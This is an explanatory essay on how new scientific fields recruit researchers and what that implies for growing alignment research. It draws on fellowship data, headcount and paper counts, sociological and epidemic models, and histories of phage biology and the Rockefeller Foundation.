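# How new scientific fields recruit researchers, and what that implies for alignment research

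## Recruitment into a new field, and the size of alignment research

A scientific field is a group of researchers who work on related problems, read one another's results and train their successors. A new field has not yet trained any researchers, so its founders trained in something else, and for some years nearly everyone who joins has to leave another career. Recruitment is how people hear of a field, learn its work, find a job in it and stay. Spending or organising meant to enlarge a field, such as courses, conferences, fellowships and university chairs, is usually called field-building.

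Established fields need little deliberate effort to recruit. A student who likes chemistry can take a degree in it, and exam results help them judge whether to continue. Hiring committees can use publications in journals that every chemist recognises to judge a stranger's work, and departments advertise chemistry posts every year.

In a young field, the few people who know the subject also do most of the research, so teaching takes time away from research. Without a degree programme, newcomers have to guess what to learn and earn no qualification for learning it. If the field has no settled journals, a committee from an older discipline may give no credit for good work. Jobs are uncertain because they often depend on one or two donors or on a company's current priorities. The people most able to contribute are those already good at a neighbouring subject, and they usually have the most to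 give up.

Organisers of training programmes use the word "pipeline" for the five steps between hearing of a field and making a career in it. For example, a software engineer hears about the field at a conference talk. She tries it by spending a few weekends reproducing a published experiment, then trains for three months under an experienced researcher. She gets a job at a research non-profit (placement) and is still doing the work five years later (retention). People drop out at every step, and getting more people through one step may only lengthen the queue for the next.

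Five factors strongly influence who gets into the field. Outreach makes people aware of it. Organisers of a safety meet-up at ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, reported that their earlier events at machine-learning conferences had drawn 150 to 300 people each. Mentorship is supervision by someone who already does the research. MATS, which cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists as the largest technical AI safety programme, gives each participant a mentor for twelve weeks. Prestige is standing that outsiders recognise. *You should go to ML conferences*, a 2024 post, estimates that about a third of the best-paper awards at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, went to work relevant to safety or alignment. A doctoral student can point to those awards when talking to a head of department who has never heard of alignment.

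Funding pays people while they retrain. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, for example, pays $8,400 a month for five months. Career risk is the pay, standing or job prospects a researcher could lose by entering a field that may not last. If a computer vision specialist changes subject and their funder withdraws three years later, they have a three-year gap in their vision publications, the only ones vision laboratories care about. Researchers also face career risk after they enter the field. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives inside AI safety work against ambitious research, and thanked people who had tried ambitious directions that failed and had received neither money nor acclaim for it.

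### Alignment research and the ways into it

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. It includes interpretability, which studies a model's internal calculations to work out how it arrives at its answers, and red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out when it misbehaves. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes policy and governance. Most published counts cover "technical AI safety", which also includes work on misuse and security, so they are somewhat too broad to measure alignment research alone.

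Alignment research still has no standard entry route, but by late 2026 several are well established. The easiest is an introductory course, such as those on AI strategy and governance that the training organisation BlueDot runs several times a year. Coding bootcamps are the next step up in difficulty. ARENA, in London, takes engineers for four to five weeks, pays for their travel, lodging and meals, and asks for competent Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. It also publishes its full curriculum, so people who don't get a place can work through it alone.

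A fellowship is a paid research placement of weeks or months under a mentor, with no promise of a job afterwards. cleverhack describes fellowships as the most common route from outside the field into a research role. MATS pays $1,250 a week and provides $2,000 a week of computing. At LASR Labs in London, small teams spend thirteen weeks taking one project from conception to publication, on a stipend of £15,000. Astra's organisers say that applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety. According to a May 2026 roadmap that cleverhack cites, the selective full-time programmes accept roughly 3 to 10 per cent of applicants and Anthropic's programme accepts about 1.6 per cent, even though the fellowships may turn out 2,000 or more people in 2026.

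In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a post from December 2026, Garg describes months of applying in AI safety, mostly without success at the time of writing. Applying meant reading mentors' pages one by one, project by project. Garg collected and labelled the projects offered by four fellowships to learn which research directions the field was prioritizing, whereas a chemistry student could have consulted a course catalogue.

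A doctorate is still an option, though students normally enrol in computer science and come to alignment through a supervisor. MIT and New York University, among others, have research groups of this kind. A doctorate takes years, but employers outside the field recognise the degree, which considerably lowers the career risk.

Finally, AI companies hire directly, mostly people with a research record. Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading researchers far exceeded supply, and that Google DeepMind was reportedly holding some staff to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months. A reputation for taking safety seriously seems to help a company recruit. Fortune's example was Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Leike already worked on alignment, so his move did not enlarge the field. Hiring does that only when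 the person previously worked on something else.

### How many people

The best-documented headcount comes from Stephen McAleese's 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's informal writing appears. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff grew from about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs; two half-time workers count as one) in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Non-technical staff grew from about 100 to about 500 over the same period, bringing the 2025 total to about 1,100 FTEs.

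McAleese listed every AI safety organisation that searching turned up, including 70 technical ones. For each, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). The estimates for the 67 technical organisations still active in 2025 add up to 604 FTEs.

The doubling of technical staff probably holds up. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is less certain, because the 2022 and 2025 totals come from different lists and the later one is longer. McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical staff is about 21 per cent a year, which, counting back from 600, implies about 340 people in 2022, close to the original 300. The rate for non-technical staff is about 30 per cent a year, which implies about 230 people in 2022, more than double the original 100. Both of these back-projections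 are unreliable, because the newer model assigns each organisation its present staff from the year it was founded, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. But much of the apparent rise in policy and governance staff is likely to come from better counting.

Readers of the post found other gaps. The method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses professors who work on alignment in ordinary computer science departments and company engineers who spend part of the week on it. Its coverage of Chinese groups is also thin. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the table. One commenter noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upwards each time, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. The table also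 overcounts in places, because it includes a few broad institutes whose staff mostly study other things.

The AI companies are the largest source of uncertainty. McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 20 governance staff at the last two. The only newer figure is a rough count by Olson (2026) that covers just safety staff at the leading companies, published in March in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

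Olson counts 373 people where McAleese counts 105. Hiring in the intervening months explains some of the gap, but most of it must come from different definitions of a safety role, and the summary doesn't define the term. If it includes people who filter harmful content or write usage policies, much of the difference has nothing to do with alignment. Nobody seems to have published a full recount for 2026. A reasonable estimate is that the field had between 600 and 1,200 technical staff in late 2025 and has grown since. The upper figure is McAleese's total with the commenter's largest correction.

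### How many papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, as other scientists do in journals, so counting accepted papers measures the field without relying on anyone's list of organisations. One count covers every paper since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading conferences. It used a language model to classify each paper as about AI safety or not, based on the title and abstract. Silva and Oduro (2026) did much the same for ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 in *Whose Safety?*, which argues that safety research neglects racial harm.

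| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The two series track each other closely, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both used DeepSeek models and a narrow definition centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk.

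A wider definition of safety research gives more papers but a smaller proportional rise. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, reports more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12 per cent of all papers at its chosen conferences, up from about 600 and 9 per cent in 2022. The number of papers slightly more than tripled in those three years, compared with a fifteenfold rise, from 48 to 744, on the narrow three-conference measure.

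Two reasonable definitions of AI safety can differ widely. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broad definition that includes robustness and explainability. When Silva and Oduro applied their own scheme to 1,882 of the papers in that safety category, only 27 per cent were classified as safety. Most of the rest were classified as reliability or general machine learning.

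Still, on any of these definitions, the number of papers has grown faster than McAleese's headcount, which only doubled over the same three years. A second pass over the three-conference papers suggests that this is because most of the new papers come from people outside the organisations in that headcount, presumably machine-learning researchers who took up a safety topic without passing through any course or fellowship. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with retrievable full text, 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019.

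Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers in their sample were all on safety. Only 1,233 of them had written two or more, and the other 87 per cent appear once. Some of those are students at the start of a career and some are co-authors who ran one experiment, so this doesn't measure retention well. It does suggest that the number of people who have written a safety paper is a poor guide to how many work on safety.

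Conference counts also favour the topics that reviewers like. In Silva and Oduro's sample, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72 per cent of safety papers. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, has two papers in six years, although about ten people work on it at the non-profit Redwood Research. Much of that work appears as preprints, reports and blog posts, which is an ordinary career risk for a researcher who may later want a university job.

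### What the evidence can show

None of these counts explains the growth. Judging a course or a grant requires knowing its counterfactual effect, the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. If 70 of a fellowship's 100 graduates now work in alignment, and 50 of them would have done so anyway, the fellowship added 20 researchers. The 50 is hard to estimate. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants risks selection bias, because the two groups differed beforehand. The fellows were probably stronger and keener, which is why they got in. Studying only successful fields creates survivorship bias. Histories of these fields feature charismatic founders and generous patrons, but they don't show how many failed fields had both.

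The kinds of evidence on recruitment cope with these problems to different degrees. Sociological theory can suggest how newcomers are won over and what to look for, but a mechanism can be plausible without having operated. Histories of particular fields show the order of events and people's motives over decades, but they cover one case at a time and are especially open to survivorship bias unless someone also writes up the failures. Controlled comparisons come closest to measuring a counterfactual effect. The researcher either assigns people to a programme at random or finds a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects some people or fields but not similar ones. Most such studies come from older and larger sciences, and their results may not carry over to a field of a thousand people. Career data, drawn from publications or employment records, can follow thousands of people as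 they change subject or leave research, though it rarely shows why they did. Programme records are good evidence on placement but usually have no comparison group. Interviews and surveys are the best source on motives, but they mostly reach people who are still in the field and are likely to miss those who left after being rejected from fellowships.

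## Theories and models of how new fields gain members

By 2005 sociologists had written many case studies of new disciplines but few general accounts of how they form. That year Scott Frickel and Neil Gross attempted one in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, borrowing from research on political protest. Nicholas Mullins had earlier described the stages a specialty passes through, whereas Frickel and Gross asked which conditions make a new field likely to start and succeed.

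### Fields as movements

Frickel and Gross define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a fairly coherent research programme that other scientists or scholars resist. Its core practices clash with accepted practice in its discipline. It is political in a broad sense because its success would redistribute jobs, money and attention. It depends on organised collective action and lasts for a limited time. Its aims can range from raising a neglected topic to redrawing the boundaries of a discipline.

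This definition requires a movement to face resistance, and alignment meets that requirement only in part. Most safety papers now come from authors with no confirmed link to the field's own organisations. A machine-learning researcher who takes up a safety topic because conferences now accept it hasn't joined a movement in this sense.

One of the four propositions that follow the definition is that movements are more likely to emerge when people of high standing object to the direction of their discipline. Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, explains in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* that a grievance makes people psychologically ready to join. Complaints can also come from new arrivals, such as the women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that its accepted wisdom didn't match their experience. High standing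 probably also helps because a famous professor can spend five years on an unpopular question and still have a job, and a student who wants to work on it can point to the professor's example.

Once a movement exists, it is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources such as research funding, jobs, rare equipment or data, and intellectual prestige. Resources matter because a sympathetic outsider can become a full-time member only if somebody pays them. The theory has no separate proposition about career risk, and this one comes closest to addressing it.

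Frickel and Gross also expect movements to do better when they have more places where members can have sustained contact with potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments. An influential advocate in one of these places can spend months persuading colleagues. By this reasoning, twelve weeks with a MATS mentor should influence each person much more than an evening meet-up at a conference, though the meet-up reaches more people.

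The remaining proposition concerns framing, or presenting the movement's ideas to fit the concerns of potential members. Frickel and Gross connect framing to intellectual identity, a researcher's sense of what kind of scholar they are. For example, an organiser might describe red-teaming to a security engineer as penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems to find weak points. The engineer can then take up the new subject and still feel that they belong to the same profession.

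Little objects that these propositions mostly state enabling conditions. "Resources make success more likely", for example, doesn't explain how a particular grant produced a particular recruit. Frickel and Gross themselves insisted that a theory must specify the precise mechanisms by which a field's surroundings shape a movement, but Little points out that they discussed few concrete ones. Little prefers the approach of Charles Tilly, who studied political conflict and thought that recurring processes explain episodes of protest better than shared background conditions do.

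Two of the propositions are also hard to test. Successful movements attract money, so a movement may be well funded because it was already succeeding. It is also difficult to tell whether a framing resonates until people have joined. In the theory's favour, Frickel and Gross deliberately considered movements that failed, which gives some protection against survivorship bias.

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, published an interview with Frickel (Muehlhauser, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Asked who might use his theory in practice, Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their own field, but said that the theory was "still under development" as a recipe. He thought the belief that the best new ideas drive science was largely mistaken. In his view a good idea is necessary but not enough, and ideas win when their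 champions build networks and alliances.

Frickel acknowledged that later scholars had mostly extended the theory, for instance to the role of emotions, without challenging it. He said that case studies, by design, don't produce general knowledge, because each describes a single instance in detail. He wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines, countries and kinds of university. He also wanted to know whether new fields come in waves, as protests do. Social psychology and criminology appeared in the 1930s, and women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s, but he hadn't yet found a systematic way to identify movements across disciplines and decades. Without such comparisons, the four propositions are a sensible checklist, but they don't show which factors matter most, so a funder can't use them to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on salaries or research retreats.

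### Fields as epidemics

Mathematical models quantify such factors but treat researchers as interchangeable. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) reviews many of these models, including two simple ones of how people adopt a new technology. Suppose that K people might adopt it and N of them already have. If everyone hears of it from a broadcast, new adopters appear at the rate a(K − N), where a is a constant. This rate is highest at the start and falls as fewer potential adopters remain. If people hear of it only from one another, the rate is bN(K − N), where b is another constant. Growth is then slow at first, fastest when half of the K people have adopted, and slow again at the end. Word of mouth can't start from zero adopters, so outreach should matter most at the beginning.

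Epidemic models can include the delay between hearing about a field and becoming a researcher in it. *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) modelled the spread of Feynman diagrams, a pictorial method for calculating how particles interact. One of the team had reconstructed, author by author, who learned the method from whom in the United States and Britain between 1949 and 1954. Physicists almost always learned it in person, from a teacher or a peer, over a period of apprenticeship. Japanese physicists adopted it especially fast because they had already developed similar methods. Scientific isolation and institutional resistance slowed its spread in the Soviet Union.

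Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, then applied a general version of the model to six fields. They divided the relevant population N into four groups. S (susceptible) are people who might join, E (exposed) are people in training, I (infected) are people publishing on the topic, and R (recovered) are people who have stopped. The numbers change as follows:

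dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

New potential recruits, such as graduate students, arrive at the rate Λ. The term βSI/N is the number of people who start training each year after contact with active researchers, so β reflects both how often contact happens and how likely it is to recruit someone. Trainees begin to publish at the rate κ, so training takes 1/κ years on average. The ρ term shortens training for those who keep meeting active researchers. Active researchers stop at the rate γ, so they publish on the topic for 1/γ years on average. The ratio R0 = β/γ is the number of people one active researcher recruits while nearly everyone else is still outside the field.

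For each field, the team searched publication databases for the cumulative number of authors over time, then used a computer to search for the values that best reproduced that curve. The last column of the table below is a separate measure, explained after the fits.

| Field | Contact rate β (per year) | Training time (years) | Active period (years) | R0 | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 13.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 | 1.28 |
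| Cosmic strings | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.13 |
| Quantum computing | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.37 |
| H5N1 influenza (bird flu) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| Prions (infectious proteins) | 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.78 |

The training times are the most believable result, ranging from 1.4 to 5 years, about the length of a postdoc or a doctorate. The thirteen weeks at LASR Labs would put alignment far below this range unless participants' earlier years in machine learning count as training.

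Contact was most effective in the two purely theoretical fields and least effective in the mainly experimental ones. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that a pencil-and-paper technique is easier to pass on than the skill of running a laboratory. The repeated-contact rate ρ was estimated at or near zero in most fields, with prions the clear exception. Taken at face value, this means the growth can be explained without sustained mentoring, contrary to the history of Feynman diagrams and to Frickel and Gross's claim about meeting places. The team acknowledged that detecting mentoring might require a different kind of model. That seems the better explanation, since a curve of total authors contains no information about who met whom.

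The equations also assume that anyone can meet anyone else, which isn't true in real fields. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, studied eight fields and found that small, separate groups of co-authors joined into one large network as each field matured. *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (2009) modelled links directly, but between subject areas instead of people. In its model, a subject could pick up research on kinesin, a protein that carries loads inside cells, only through its links to other subjects.

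The fits also leave open whether fields grew by persuading outsiders or because more people were entering science. In cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, the number of authors rose almost linearly for over twenty years. Bettencourt, Castillo-Chávez and colleagues (2006), in *Population Modeling of the Emergence and Development of Scientific Fields*, doubled the contact rate in the fitted model and the curve hardly changed. The growth came almost entirely from a pool of potential recruits that expanded by 7 per cent a year. An R0 of 64 is therefore not evidence that each cosmologist recruited 64 others. For quantum computing, the team got a good fit only by starting the supply of new recruits in 1990. For carbon nanotubes, the paper gives a recruitment rate of 4 per cent a year in its table but 40 to 50 per cent in its text.

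Exit is the weakest part of the model. A cumulative count doesn't record anyone leaving, so departures have to be inferred from the shape of the growth curve. This may be why cosmic-string theorists appear to lose interest after seven months. Each fit also used up to nine adjustable numbers (five rates and four starting sizes) to match one smooth curve. A close match shows that contagion could have produced the growth, but other processes could have produced the same curve.

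The last column of the table describes productivity. The team found that the number of new papers in a field each year is proportional to its number of new authors raised to a power α. With α at 1.37, as in quantum computing, doubling the number of new authors multiplies the number of new papers by about 2.6. With α at 0.78, as in prion research, it multiplies them by only 1.7. Quantum computing had an α of 1.0 until about 1994, which rose to 1.37 after new algorithms and experiments gave people tractable problems to work on. The team acknowledged that the funding and media attention that followed could also explain the increase.

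Their 2006 report also sketched two extensions relevant to recruitment. The first divides training into several stages, each of which reduces R0 by the share of people who leave during it. If a fifth leave at each of four stages, only 41 per cent finish. The second adds "stiflers", sceptics who persuade potential recruits to stay away. Stiflers would represent the resistance that Frickel and Gross include in their definition, but none of the six fits included them.

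### Movement between fields

An epidemic model follows one field and treats everyone else as a pool of outsiders. The Bruckner-Ebeling-Scharnhorst model, named after its three developers, follows several fields at once, so that one field's recruits are another's losses. In its basic form, with x_i as the number of scientists in field i, the equation is:

dx_i/dt = (A_i − D_i)x_i + Σ_j (A_ij x_j − A_ji x_i)

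A_i is the rate at which field i trains newcomers to science, and D_i is the rate at which its members retire or leave research. A_ij is the share of field j's scientists who move to field i each year, and A_ji is the share who move the other way. Σ_j sums over all the other fields. In a more elaborate version, A_ij rises with x_i, so a field attracts more people the larger it already is, much as in contagion.

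*Selforganization models for field mobility of physicists* (Ebeling and Scharnhorst, 1986) based an early version of the model on data from five subfields of American physics between 1968 and 1970. Four were shrinking by 6 to 8.5 per cent a year, while earth and planetary physics grew from 486 people to 581. The movement rates imply that about 47 physicists a year moved into it from the other four subfields and about 21 moved out to them. The net gain of 26 was slightly more than half of the subfield's yearly growth, though at most 1.2 per cent of any other subfield's members moved to it in a year. A small field can therefore grow quickly by drawing a small share of people from larger fields nearby, and alignment is in roughly that position next to machine learning. The data cover only two years, and Ebeling and Scharnhorst offered the model as a guide-line, not a finished method.

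Their equations come from biology, but they also pointed out that scientists can move from a dying field to another, whereas the members of a species die with it. The career risk of joining a field therefore depends on how easily people can leave it as well as on how long it lasts.

In *Trends in condensed matter physics*, Attaccalite and Barland (2012) estimated how long topics last by tracking the share of physics abstracts on 28 topics, from spin glasses to superconductivity. Most topics rose quickly and then declined slowly. In their model, a topic's growth slows as its membership nears the number of researchers it can support, and that number shrinks as researchers use up the available discoveries and grants. The average lifetime of a topic was about 25 years before 1995, already shorter than most careers, and 10 years after 1995. They considered the data too noisy to prove that research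 is speeding up, and some topics with industrial uses, such as silicon, never declined.

### How fast mentors can multiply

In the epidemic model, someone who has just published a first paper can immediately bring in others. Becoming a competent supervisor usually takes longer, and experienced mentors seem to be scarce in alignment. A field's mentor capacity is the number of newcomers its experienced researchers can supervise well at one time. The following calculation uses assumed numbers to illustrate how mentor capacity limits growth.

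Suppose that each mentor trains k people a year, that a share p of them become mentors T years later, and that a fraction d of mentors leave each year. If M(t) is the number of mentors at time t, today's new mentors come from the people trained T years ago:

dM/dt = k p M(t − T) − d M(t)

If the number of mentors grows at a steady rate g, there were only e^(−gT) times as many T years ago. Substituting this gives:

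g + d = k p e^(−gT)

With k = 2, p = 0.2, T = 4 and d = 0.05, g is about 16 per cent a year. A field with 100 mentors today had about 53 four years ago. They trained 106 people that year, of whom 21 now become mentors. Five of the 100 leave, so the net gain is 16. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

| Change | Growth in mentors per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 4.3 years |
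| Each mentor trains 4 people a year, not 2 | 25% | 2.8 years |
| Trainees become mentors after 2 years, not 4 | 21% | 3.3 years |
| 30% of trainees become mentors, not 20% | 21% | 3.3 years |
| 2.5% of mentors leave each year, not 5% | 17% | 4.0 years |

Keeping existing mentors helps least here, because departures are already small compared with arrivals. Growth also depends on how soon successors become mentors, not only on how many do. If 5 per cent of mentors leave each year, the average mentor stays 20 years and trains 40 people, 8 of whom become mentors. Halving T leaves that 8 unchanged but raises the growth rate by a third.

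Training more people per mentor gives the largest gain, but it is also the change most likely to lower p, because a mentor with four trainees instead of two has half as much time for each. If p falls from 0.2 to 0.1, growth drops back to 16 per cent. Every 100 mentors would then produce 360 people a year who never become mentors, compared with 160 when each mentor had two trainees. The calculation does not include whether there are jobs for these people, or the research that mentors give up to teach.

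The calculation also leaves out people who arrive ready to supervise. If senior researchers from other fields joined each year in numbers equal to 5 per cent of existing mentors, growth would rise from 16 to 19 per cent without a four-year wait. A change in training adds no mentors until T years have passed. A steady rate also describes a very small field poorly because, as Vitanov and Ausloos note, chance events matter much more there, and two resignations can halt a field that has five mentors.

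Another omission is reputation. In *Drawing Insights from a Small Model of the Growth of a Management Science Field*, Richardson simulated the field of system dynamics, a method for modelling organisations, as a mix of novices and experts whose visible work attracts or deters newcomers depending on its quality. Raising the normal growth rate of practitioners from 15 to 20 per cent a year left the field smaller in the long run, because more low-quality novice work was visible. Advertising the field won many more supporters but hardly any more practitioners. Showing 30 per cent of novices' work instead of 70 per cent produced dramatic growth. That result would be a concern for alignment, where fellowships encourage participants to publish, but it depends heavily on the assumption that expert work is ten times as good as novice work. Richardson chose the model's numbers for plausibility and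 didn't fit them to data.

Mentoring also did very well in Richardson's model. Cutting the time to become an expert by 40 per cent multiplied the number of practitioners several times over, and raising the quality of novices' work increased it even more. But the model doesn't limit mentoring by the number of experts available, or subtract the hours they spend on it from their own research.

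## Histories of three fields that grew: molecular biology, bioethics, and law and economics

Historians can sometimes use letters, memoirs and foundation archives to explain why one physicist left physics for biology while a colleague stayed, which a growth curve can't show. Good records survive for molecular biology, bioethics, and law and economics. Organisers in these fields used most of the methods that alignment organisers use now, including short courses, fellowships, research centres and money for people changing subject.

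### Delbrück's phage group

Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, was a visiting fellow at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in the late 1930s and wanted to know what a gene is and how it copies itself. Caltech's geneticists worked on fruit flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, Delbrück thought even flies were too complex for this question and chose to study bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. A single phage produces about 200 copies in half an hour, so an experiment takes hours, whereas breeding fruit flies takes weeks.

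By the time the fellowship ended, the Second World War had made it almost impossible for Delbrück to return to his old job in Berlin. He took a junior post teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of the largest private funders of American science, paid half his salary on condition that Vanderbilt left half his time free for biology. The National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993) describes this arrangement, which removed much of the career risk because Delbrück could work on phages and still have a physicist's job.

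Recruitment was slow at first. Vanderbilt gave Delbrück no biology students, and in seven years there he recruited one person, the geneticist A. H. Doermann. At the end of 1940 he met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working on phage in New York, and they arranged to spend the next summer on joint experiments at Cold Spring Harbor, a biology laboratory on Long Island. They then read some papers by Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St Louis. Recruiting Hershey took most of 1943, even though he already worked on phage. Delbrück invited him to Nashville for a few days early in the year, and Luria gave a seminar in St Louis at the end of it.

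In 1944 Delbrück removed another obstacle to the field's growth. Most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so nobody could compare results. He negotiated what the group called the phage treaty, an agreement to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. From then on a newcomer could repeat a published experiment and add to it.

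The phage course began at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer of 1945, and Delbrück was its main instructor for the first three years. The National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) credits the laboratory's director, Milislav Demerec, with making it possible. Demerec was a geneticist who had switched from fruit flies to bacteria and phages. Delbrück designed the course for physicists and biochemists as well as biologists. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, basic calculus and exponential functions, which would have deterred some biologists but not physicists. Maloy, in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, describes the course and its successors as hands-on training in new experimental methods.

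Students ranged from recent PhDs to Leo Szilard, an eminent physicist, who took the course in 1947 and later sent others. Lark (2015), a biologist, recalled that Szilard decided over lunch that Lark didn't need a job and should spend the summer taking either the phage course or another in California. Lark applied to the phage course and asked for work to cover the tuition. Demerec had no jobs to offer but forwarded the application to the course's instructor, who accepted Lark a week later.

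The course ran for 26 summers and taught well over 400 people. Of about 130 students in the first ten years, at least 30 (23 per cent) became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high rate for a summer course, but some of the 30 were probably already entering the field. William Hayes, who wrote the Academy's memoir of Delbrück, claimed only that the course must have confirmed their initial interest.

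Recruits trained for longer at Caltech, which gave Delbrück a chair of biology at the end of 1946. Edgar and Wood, in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life*, recalled that many leading molecular biologists had been doctoral students or postdoctoral fellows in his group there. Jean Weigle, who joined in 1948, had been a professor of physics in Geneva. Neville Symonds had been working on wave mechanics in Dublin with Erwin Schrödinger, whose popular book *What Is Life?* made bold predictions about the nature of the gene. James Watson, a biologist by training, said that the book's portrayal of Delbrück was his main incentive. Until 1953 the phage field drew roughly equal numbers of recruits from the physical and biological sciences, according to the National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*.

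Of the five factors, mentorship and prestige seem to have been the strongest in this group. The prestige came from physics, since phage research had little of its own. Delbrück, Luria and Hershey received the Nobel Prize only in 1969, for work that Caltech's magazine Engineering and Science dated to between 1937 and about 1952.

Delbrück's charm probably explains less than his admirers suggest. In the early 1950s he turned to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that bends towards light, and from 1965 he organised eight workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, each about two months long. They attracted just over 100 people in twelve years, and the fungus never became a standard laboratory organism. Phage research had the same founder and place, but phages were quicker to work with and bore directly on what genes are made of, which many scientists wanted to know.

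### The Rockefeller Foundation's programme

Delbrück's half-salary was a small part of a large programme. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation hired Warren Weaver, a mathematician, to direct its work in the natural sciences. Until then its officers had mostly avoided choosing research projects, for fear the public would accuse a rich foundation of dictating to scientists. Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, puts its spending on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933 at $45 million, nearly all of it on buildings and endowments and most of it at a few institutions.

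Weaver chose the problems himself, mainly the physics and chemistry of living processes, and then looked for people to work on them. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, describes him visiting laboratories across the United States and Europe and using fellowships and grants to draw physicists and chemists into biology. In 1938 he named the new subject molecular biology. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee who reviewed the foundation's policy in 1934, warned that if a foundation announces an interest, "there will be plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for it. Researchers who join a field for its funding may leave when the funding ends.

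A 2026 article in FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, urges AI donors to copy Weaver. It reports that about 80 per cent of his division's budget went to molecular biology for some two decades. By its count, the foundation had supported 15 of the 18 people who won Nobel prizes for molecular biology by 1965, on average about twenty years before the prize. These figures suggest that Weaver was good at finding talented people early, but they are weaker evidence that he turned them into molecular biologists. A foundation that funds most of the leading laboratories in a subject will have funded most of its prizewinners, and the count leaves out everyone he supported who did not win a prize.

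Kohler's history gives reasons to think that something like molecular biology would have appeared anyway. By the 1920s the hope of reforming biology with physics and chemistry was common, and it had champions in genetics, embryology and the study of hormones. Weaver's real innovation was a new role for the funder, who would survey a large area of science and decide which parts of it to promote. He also had a ready supply of recruits, because the Rockefeller Foundation, by its own account, had already spent more than a decade paying for fellowships and university research in physics and chemistry.

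The Depression also helped. Many people blamed physical science for unemployment, and some proposed a moratorium on research. Kohler notes that some physical scientists turned to biology and psychology to find problems that might restore their standing. The Depression also narrowed Weaver's plan. His first detailed proposal covered mathematics, earth science and psychology as well as biology. The foundation's president cut it almost entirely to living processes, and the trustees dropped the remaining earth science in 1934, when the return on the endowment had fallen by about a third. Weaver concentrated on one young field partly because the budget was cut, though FreakTakes presents the choice as a deliberate act of courage.

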